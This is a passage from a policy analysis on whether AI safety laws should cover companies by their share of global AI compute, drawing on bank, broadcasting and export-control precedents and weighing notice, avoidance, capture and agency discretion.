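A compute law could similarly use a company's share of compute to decide whether to cover it, and its absolute amount of compute to decide how much to require of it. The law would then cover few companies, and their duties would increase as they grew. But it would stop covering a company whose share fell below the threshold.

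The Basel Committee can calculate exact shares because banks report the same items to their national supervisors, using the same definitions. It also divides by the total for a sample of large banks and ignores thousands of smaller ones. A compute regulator could similarly use the combined holdings of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX as its total, and would then not have to estimate how many chips China has. Together, these firms owned about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

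But 5% of that smaller total is 785,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, which would put CoreWeave, with about 852,000, above the threshold instead of below it. Keeping the threshold at 1 million would require setting it at about 6.4% of the sample. The total would also change abruptly whenever a company joined or left the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, so they would need a separate sample of users.

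### Caps on deposits, liabilities and television audiences

The three American caps in the table limit how large a company can become through purchases or new licenses. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 bars the Federal Reserve from approving an interstate bank purchase if the buyer and its affiliates would then control more than 10% of deposits in insured American banks. Every insured bank reports its deposits to regulators each quarter, so the national deposit total is nearly complete.

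The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a limit for financial companies in general. A company may not merge with or buy another if the result would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. For most banks, "liabilities" here means risk-weighted assets minus regulatory capital, not the figure in their published accounts. An artificial unit like this one or the H100-equivalent can work if the regulator uses it to measure both the company and the total.

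Both limits let a bank grow by attracting customers, and both have an exception for failing banks. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits when it bought most of the newly failed First Republic Bank in May 2023.

The liabilities cap gives companies the clearest advance notice. By July 1 each year, the Fed publishes the total that applies for the next 12 months. It uses the average of the two most recent year-end totals, which smooths out unusual years. A bank planning a purchase can therefore calculate whether the deal is legal.

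The averaging would be a mistake for compute. The world had about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, an average of 13.5 million. A 5% threshold based on that average would be 675,000 H100-equivalents for July 2026 to June 2027. That was only about 2% of the chips sold by July 2026, and it would be 0.8% by the following June if growth continued at 2.6 times a year.

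The television cap shows how a counting rule can outlast the reason for it. Congress set the cap at 39% of television households in 2004, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tried to raise it from 35% to 45%. The compromise allowed Viacom and News Corporation to keep their stations, which already reached more than 35%. A company's reach includes every television household in the markets where it has a station, whether or not they watch it.

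The FCC had long counted only half the households for stations on UHF channels, whose signals used to be weaker. The switch to digital television in 2009 removed the reason for this discount. The FCC abolished it in 2016 and restored it in 2017. Under the restored rule, a company with only UHF stations in markets containing 70% of households counted as reaching 35%. In June 2025 the FCC again asked for comments on whether to change or abolish the cap. If a compute law fixed today's conversion rates between chips, those rates could become outdated much sooner than the UHF discount did, because new generations of chips arrive every year or two.

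The television cap is also a precedent for using the figures of a private company, Nielsen, in law. A compute regulator might at first have to use Epoch AI's figures in the same way. But Epoch has to estimate most chip sales, while Nielsen counts households, for which census data exist, and broadcasters already use its numbers to sell advertising.

The regulator applies these caps when a company asks for permission to buy something, so it has to measure only that company, once. A compute-share trigger would require regular measurements of every company near the threshold. It would also let a company buy as many chips as it wanted but impose extra duties on it above the threshold, as the Digital Services Act and the bank rules do. The American caps are therefore useful models for publishing a total, but they offer little support for attaching safety duties to a share.

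### The AI Diffusion rule

Lawmakers and officials have applied percentages to compute itself in export controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. The aims stated in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included keeping the technology from moving offshore and having the world's AI run "on American rails".

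Companies based in the United States or a short list of close allies could apply for a special status that let them build data centers in many other countries without a license for each shipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, attached three limits to that status:

- A company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies.
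- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
- A company based in the United States could place no more than 50% outside the country.

The total was the processing performance of all advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Companies would have reported their chips for each facility every February and August, including any they had lost, broken or resold.

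An American company with 1 million H100-equivalents could thus have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the allied group and up to 70,000 in any one country outside it. If it had 80,000 in one such country, it could have met the 7% limit by moving 10,000 of them elsewhere or by buying 143,000 more for its American data centers, because 80,000 is 7% of 1.143 million.

Each company already knew its own total, so nobody had to estimate anyone else's chips. But because the percentages were shares of that total, they did not reflect a company's size. A company with 10,000 chips would have faced the same percentage limits as one with 5 million. The rule also counted only chips that a company owned, so it would have counted few at OpenAI or Anthropic.

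For other exports, the rule set a fixed quota for each country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the quota at 790 million units of processing performance, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

The country quotas raised a problem that the company percentages avoided. *Export Controls on AI Chips*, a critique of the draft rule by the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that a seller could not know whether its next shipment would put a country over its cap unless a government office added up everyone's sales. Officials would also have to choose between applicants if, for example, a country had room for 25,000 chips and three companies each applied to ship 10,000. Publishing a running count of sales would solve the first problem but not the second.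 A trigger for safety duties would also need a published count, but officials would not have to choose between applicants because the trigger would not ration chips.

The percentages never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would not enforce the rule. BIS said the requirements would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These are objections to the breadth of the export controls, and BIS did not argue that a percentage of a company's compute was impossible to calculate.

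The rule remained in force for another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that it was still legally in effect, even though Commerce was acting as if it were not. Commerce formally rescinded it on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the new rule removed the whole data center authorization, which had contained the percentages.

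Under the replacement, which uses a fixed amount, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Arguments over counting continue because the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method for adding sites together.

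The Trump administration set one export percentage itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200, let exporters seek case-by-case approval for sales to China. For each product, an exporter had to show that the processing performance it shipped to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of what it had shipped to American customers. An exporter that had sold 600,000 of a chip in the United States could ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau. Here too, the total came from the company's own sales records.

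### China's compute as a share of America's

Representative John Moolenaar has proposed limits that would require the government to estimate national totals. In June 2025, he suggested that no more than 49% of advanced US compute should be overseas and no more than 10% in countries that are not treaty allies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). That August, in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), he asked the Commerce Department to keep China's total compute at or below 10% of America's.

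The letter combined the cap with a test of chip performance. Under that test, American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best ones China could make in large numbers. Moolenaar also wanted to cap total compute because a limit on individual chips does not stop a buyer from connecting many weaker ones. He said total compute had received too little attention in earlier controls.

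His SCALE Act, introduced in April 2026, contains both tests, though the performance test is its most detailed part. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), an exported chip could have at most 110% of the performance of the best chip that China or another country of concern makes in large enough volume to meet at least 25% of those countries' yearly demand. If no chip met the 25% condition, Commerce would deny all applications.

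Separately, Commerce would presume that it should deny any license that would take these countries' AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States. Moolenaar halved the percentage but made it a presumption that officials could overcome. The letter counted only chips that China made or bought, while the bill also counts chips abroad that Chinese companies can use over the internet.

In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar argues that the bill's objective metrics would protect national security and give American businesses a level playing field. The announcement gives no reason for the change from 10% to 5%.

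ChinaTalk estimates that China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States, so China passed 5% long ago. The presumption applies if a license "would cause" the total to exceed 5%, and an exporter could argue that one more shipment would not cause this because the total is already above 5%. A clearer text would apply the presumption whenever the total was above 5% after the shipment.

The result also depends on whether the law compares chips in use or chips produced. Moolenaar's letter cites a forecast of up to 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which is up to about 1.4% of the roughly 14 million AI chips that American companies were deploying that year. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) relied on an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Both figures are below 5% because they leave out the chips that China has imported,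 smuggled in or rented. The letter's comparison also doesn't adjust for differences in chip speed.

The SCALE Act counts hardware that is "accessible" to Chinese companies, which might mean either the chips they rent or every chip that a cloud provider would rent to them. The second reading could include much of the world's cloud capacity. A compute-share law for AI developers should refer to capacity that a company has reserved or used, since both appear in billing records.

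The SCALE Act matters for a compute-share trigger mainly because it would make the government estimate the national total. Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would report China's hardware to Congress as a percentage of the hardware in the United States, measured by processing power, connection speed and memory bandwidth. They would have to publish the metrics but not the American total, and the detailed assessment would go to congressional committees. A company could not rely on a total that only those committees had seen. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a science-policy bill tracker, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

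### Giving companies notice of the total

American courts expect a regulator to tell companies what the law requires before punishing them. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside FCC findings against the Fox and ABC networks because the agency had not given them fair notice that brief indecency could break its rules. A compute law that punished a company for exceeding 5% of an unpublished total would be open to the same challenge, because the company could not have calculated its share.

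The regulator could avoid this by announcing the threshold in H100-equivalents before each period it applies to. For example, it could measure the total on December 31, publish it in mid-February and use it from April to June. If the total was 20 million, every company would know six weeks ahead that the threshold was 1 million, or 5% of the total. But with growth of 2.6 times a year, the total would reach about 32 million by the end of June, and 1 million would be only 3.1% of it.

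To stay closer to 5%, the regulator could use a forecast. In February it would forecast a total of about 29 million for mid-May and announce a threshold of 1.4 million. If chip sales stopped unexpectedly and the total stayed at 20 million, that threshold would equal 7%, and companies with between 5% and 7% would escape. A regulator worried mainly about danger should use the older, lower total, while one trying to keep the list short should use the forecast.

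Corrections to compute data should apply only to later periods. Epoch AI's correction for double-counted chips, for example, was large enough to matter for Oracle. A company should not learn in June that a correction means it has been breaking the law since April. Similarly, the television law does not require a broadcaster to sell stations if population growth pushes it above 39%.

Companies also need time to comply once they know the law covers them. Banks get 14 months from the publication of the yearly list, and by then the data behind their scores are two years old. An AI company measured at 5% that bought no more chips would hold about 0.7% of the total after two years, so its duties would begin long after the reason for them no longer applied. It would still hold 3.6% after the four months that the Digital Services Act allows.

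## Competition, avoidance and the duties to attach

Companies that know the threshold in advance can plan around it. Supporters of a 5% line expect it not to affect startups, while critics expect it to discourage investment or protect the companies that already dominate the market. The size of these effects depends on how burdensome the duties are, and above all on whether they slow a company's work or only add paperwork.

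### Startups and the Illinois audits

At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's compute was 1 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $22 billion a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. No startup in the ordinary sense spends that much. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar case for a high spending threshold, arguing that it leaves small companies free to experiment, reduces regulatory pressure toward market concentration, and lets the government use its few technical experts where it needs them most.

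In May 2026, the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for SB 315, which would require yearly audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Shaw Local reports that Jeremy Kudon, who heads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because a company with that much revenue can hire lawyers.

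Kudon made two better points. The first is that as AI grows, $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money", so the bill will reach more companies each year. The second is that smaller companies that adapt an existing model may also meet the definition of a frontier developer because of the compute that went into the original. A share threshold avoids both problems because it rises with the industry and counts only the chips a company controls, which excludes those someone else used to train the original model.

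A compute-share trigger would not satisfy TechNet, a technology trade group that also criticized the bill. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. That problem would be just as serious in an audit of a company with 20% of the world's chips.

### Two kinds of regulatory capture

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. A critic could see this as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. A large company can gain from a costly rule if its smaller rivals are less able to afford it.

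David Sacks, who also objected to the 10²⁵ FLOP line, made this charge in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks replied that they should slow down voluntarily, since their companies set the pace. He wrote that if they insisted on regulation first, it would show this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Amodei later answered that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the company.

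A 5% threshold would make this kind of capture difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI could not use it to raise costs for startups, because it would apply only to the two companies and not to the startups.

The other kind of capture works through weak duties. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

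A share threshold does not prevent this. It could help the covered companies, since four or five firms can coordinate their lobbying more easily than forty. Their smaller rivals would partly counter that lobbying, because tough duties on the leaders would not apply to them.

The small number of covered companies would also affect auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) warns that auditors under the Illinois law will compete to cause the least trouble for the AI companies that pay them. If only five companies need audits, an auditor that loses one client loses a fifth of the market. The July FRONTIER Act text bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other but still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. With so few companies, a regulator could easily assign the auditors and bill the companies for the work.

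### The company that is catching up

The best argument that a share threshold penalizes investment is that a challenger with 4% of compute has to build a compliance department just as it becomes a serious competitor, while the leaders already have theirs.

If the duties cost every covered company $100 million a year, an invented figure, they would cost $100 per chip for a company with 1 million H100-equivalents and $20 per chip for one with 5 million. The $80 difference puts the smaller company at only a very small disadvantage, because each chip costs about $21,900 a year to rent.

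Duties that cause delay are more serious. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If that rule applied only to companies with more than 5% of compute, a company with 4.9% could start using each new model for research two or three months earlier than a competitor with 5.1%. Investors would notice that advantage, and the company would have a strong reason to stay below 5%. A waiting period should therefore apply to every developer with a sufficiently capable model, whatever its share of compute.

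### Firms that stay below a threshold

Economists have measured how firms respond to size thresholds in other fields. The best-known study is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. Many French labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs.

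Garicano and colleagues used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France many firms cluster just below 50 employees and the number drops sharply at 50. They compared this pattern with a model of how large the firms would be without the laws. They concluded that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP if wages could adjust only partly, or 1.3% if they could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

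The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set similar thresholds for American banks, adding requirements at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson (2018) compared banks' behavior before and after the law and found that those just below the thresholds slowed their growth. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), used the clustering of banks below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks had reported.

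These studies show that some firms do hold back to avoid regulation, and that a regulator should not rely on their own estimates of its cost. But the effect should be weaker for compute, because chips are worth so much more than compliance costs. Suppose each chip earns its user $0.50 an hour more than it costs, or about $4,380 a year. Avoiding $100 million in compliance costs is then worth giving up at most:

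$100 million ÷ $4,380 ≈ 23,000 chips

That is 2.3% of a 1-million-chip threshold. A company that wanted 1.01 million chips might stop at the threshold, but one that wanted 1.1 million would buy them and comply.

This calculation assumes that the company has to go without the chips all year. If its status for the year depended on a single day's count, it could give up 100,000 chips for one week, lose about $8 million and save $100 million. Under a rule based on the highest 90-day average, it would have to give them up for nearly the whole year, at a cost of about $440 million.

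A company can stay just below 5% of compute and still grow, unlike a French firm that refuses to pass 49 employees. If total compute grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year, the company can multiply its chips by 2.6 too. The threshold would limit it to the industry's average growth rate, which matters mainly to a company trying to overtake the leaders.

A regulator would also have to look for avoidance one company at a time. Garicano and colleagues could see a pattern across thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies are anywhere near 5% of compute. The regulator would have to examine individual decisions, such as why a company had postponed a data center. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith avoidance to be especially obvious in such a small group, and courts already have ways to look past shell companies and divided accounts.

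### When other companies change a firm's status

A company can enter or leave coverage under a share threshold because of what someone else does. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a company has 1.03 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 20 million, or 5.15%. A rival then opens a data center with 700,000 more. The total rises to 20.7 million, the first company's share falls to 4.98%, and its extra duties end.

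A merger can do the reverse. Two companies with 3% each are exempt, but if they merge, the new company has 6% and is covered, even though neither has bought a chip. This is correct under the power argument, because one management now controls twice as much compute. It makes less sense under the danger argument if the two companies keep separate research programs, although the merged company could combine its chips for one project at any time.

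The oddest case is a leading company that stops buying compute. Suppose it holds 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and adds none in a year when everyone else's combined stock grows 2.6-fold. In the same year, a smaller company grows from 1 million to 2.4 million.

| After one year | Leader keeps pace | Leader stops buying |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 52 million | 45.6 million |
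| 5% threshold | 2.6 million | 2.28 million |
| Leader's share | 20% | 8.8% |
| Smaller company's share | 4.6% | 5.3% |

If the leader buys no chips for a year out of caution, the smaller company comes under the law. If the leader buys none for a second year, its own share falls to 3.6% and its duties end, although it still has 4 million chips. It could use those chips for a dangerous project the day after its last audit, though a legislature might welcome the end of its duties as a reward for restraint.

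Delaying a training run would not have this effect, because a share threshold counts the chips a company controls. The National reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. That delay alone would leave its share unchanged. If a company instead stopped adding chips for six weeks while the total kept growing at 2.6 times a year, a share of 5.5% would fall to 4.9%.

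Because a company's status depends on total compute, companies would also lobby over how the regulator estimates that total. A company just above 5% would want the regulator to find more chips in China, for example, since a higher total would raise the threshold. Competitors that wanted that company covered would argue for a lower estimate. Fixing the threshold for a set period, as in the notice rules for banks, would limit these arguments to one round before each announcement.

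### Duties that suit a company-level trigger

A share of compute is a fact about a company, so it is best suited to duties that concern the company as a whole.

| Duty | Example | Fit with a compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal use | FRONTIER Act, large developers | Strong |
| Yearly audit of safety practices | Illinois SB 315 | Strong |
| Protection of models against theft | FRONTIER Act, large developers | Partial, since small developers can have models worth stealing |
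| Reports of safety incidents | FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Partial, since the duty is cheap enough to apply more widely |
| Government tests before release | American AI Security Act | Weak |
| Separation of AI infrastructure from AI models | National AI Charter Act | Depends on chips owned, not chips used |

Oversight of internal use is the duty that best fits a share threshold, because the amount of unseen work a company's models can do grows with its compute. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. A share threshold could also require companies above it to record which research tasks their models perform without human review, and to let an auditor inspect those records.

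Audits suit a compute-share trigger because a large company can afford them and they examine practices that affect all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention related duties, such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board and bringing in independent auditors before especially risky decisions.

The leading developers have already accepted some outside auditing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that includes internal and external safety auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors. A legal duty would add little expense for these companies, but it would prevent them from dropping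 the audits when they became inconvenient.

AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers. If the institute is right, a 5% threshold is too high for basic audits, and the law should reserve it for a stricter requirement, such as having evaluators work inside the company.

Incident reporting imposes little burden until something goes wrong, and a stolen model is dangerous no matter who built it. A share threshold would therefore be a poor replacement for the FRONTIER Act's rule, which covers every frontier developer. It could still trigger stricter duties for the largest companies, such as faster reporting or security tests by government hackers.

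A trigger based on a firm's share of compute is poorly suited to tests before release. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, which could be extended by another 30. If a 5% share triggered these tests, Google might have to submit a small translation model while a developer with 1% of compute released a powerful hacking model without review. A trigger based on the model's training compute or its measured abilities would lead to fewer such mistakes.

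Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The aim is to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. A rule like this follows from the power argument. It would need a threshold based on ownership and set well above 5%, because breaking up a company is far more drastic than auditing it.

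### Reports and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than any of these company-level duties because it includes a power to limit capability growth or the inputs to development. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The draft is still open to change. Its sponsors asked experts for comments when they published an outline on November 19, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs said the bill would adapt as the technology changed.

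A limit on inputs could cap the number of chips a company adds each year or the compute it gives to AI-run research. Such a limit works before a dangerous model exists, and a regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure capabilities. However, the limit restricts harmless work along with dangerous work. Hot Air reports that Amodei has argued for an agency that blocks models too capable for their safeguards, instead of a cap on compute.

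A reporting duty needs less evidence than a limit because a mistake costs less. In general, a duty is worth imposing if:

probability of preventing a harm × size of the harm > cost of the duty

Suppose reporting costs a company $5 million a year, again an invented figure. A limit that keeps the company from using 100,000 H100-equivalents costs it about $2.2 billion a year, at $2.50 an hour for each. To be worth imposing, the limit must prevent more than 400 times as much expected harm as reporting does. It might, since reporting alone doesn't stop a company from doing anything, but the government should have to show why. Reports also provide evidence needed for a later decision about limits.

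The FRONTIER Act already makes this distinction. A developer's size is enough to require audits and reports, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the developer asks for a hearing, the government has to justify the order.

A regulator could reasonably require a company with a 5% share of compute to report its planned growth in compute. That share would not by itself justify restricting the growth, because it does not show that the company's next 100,000 chips are dangerous.

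A limit on growth would also work badly with a share threshold. If CAISI allowed a company with a 6% share to no more than double its chips in a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, the company's share would fall to 4.6%. That would put it below the threshold, so the limit would lapse and the company could grow as fast as it liked. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the company covered until CAISI lifted the limit.

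Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, apart from emergency orders, would take effect 18 months after enactment. The world's compute would grow about fourfold in that time at its recent pace, so any limit based on the number of chips at enactment would be badly outdated by the time it took effect.

### Who sets the percentage

Congress could fix the percentage in the law, let an agency change it, or combine the two. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

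LawAI, an AI law think tank, argues that legislators need to plan for updates because a threshold can turn out to cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should, or both. It warns that legislators tend to leave out update mechanisms unless someone pushes for them. A share threshold needs fewer updates than a FLOP threshold, so it is safer to put the percentage in the law and give the agency little power to change it.

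Recent events give good reason to worry about political use of that power. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock notes that the June order relied on export-control powers not designed for AI models and gave the company no due process, whether or not the security concern behind it was justified.

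The FRONTIER Act would give power over the thresholds to an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that this official would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term. It adds that a recent Supreme Court decision ended legal protections against removing agency officials, so Congress could not easily create a more independent regulator.

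Such an official could in effect choose which companies to regulate by setting the compute percentage, because so few companies use a large share. As a rough guide, the estimates of use at the end of 2025 put the same four companies (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) above any threshold from 4% to 7%. Raising the threshold to 8% would exclude Anthropic, and lowering it to 3.5% would add SpaceXAI. These counts leave out Microsoft and Amazon, whose use is unknown.

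An administration could not use the percentage to punish Anthropic alone, because a threshold low enough to cover Anthropic also covers OpenAI, Meta and Google. It could more easily favor a friendly company by setting the threshold just above its share. A power only to raise the percentage, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would prevent the official from imposing new burdens but would still allow favors. The Canary Institute, by contrast, wants the official to be able to lower the bill's compute threshold.

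In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says supporters of open-weight models had a similar fear, that the FRONTIER Act's regulator could move the thresholds against them. The July text did not allow the regulator to lower the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can address catastrophic risks and also guarantee that the government will never restrict a model. On the separate AI Kill Switch Act, he adds that a government determined to ban open models already has other ways to do it. The June order against Anthropic supports that point, but it is also a reason to be careful about giving the government another power.

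An official could also help a company without changing the percentage. Raising the estimated world total from 20 million to 21 million would move the threshold from 1 million to 1.05 million and release a company with 1.04 million. Nobody could prove a political motive, because the change is well within the estimate's uncertainty. Changing the unit or the attribution rule could have a larger effect, because it can alter how companies rank by compute. Excluding advertising chips, for example, could release Meta while leaving smaller developers covered.

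The law should therefore restrict changes to the method at least as tightly as changes to the percentage. Congress could set the threshold at 5% and let the agency move it between 4% and 6%, with public comment, published reasons and a delay before any change took effect. At the end of 2025, moving a use threshold within that range would not have changed which of the five developers it covered. An ownership threshold would have given the agency more room to favor particular firms, because Oracle had about 5% and CoreWeave 4.3%.
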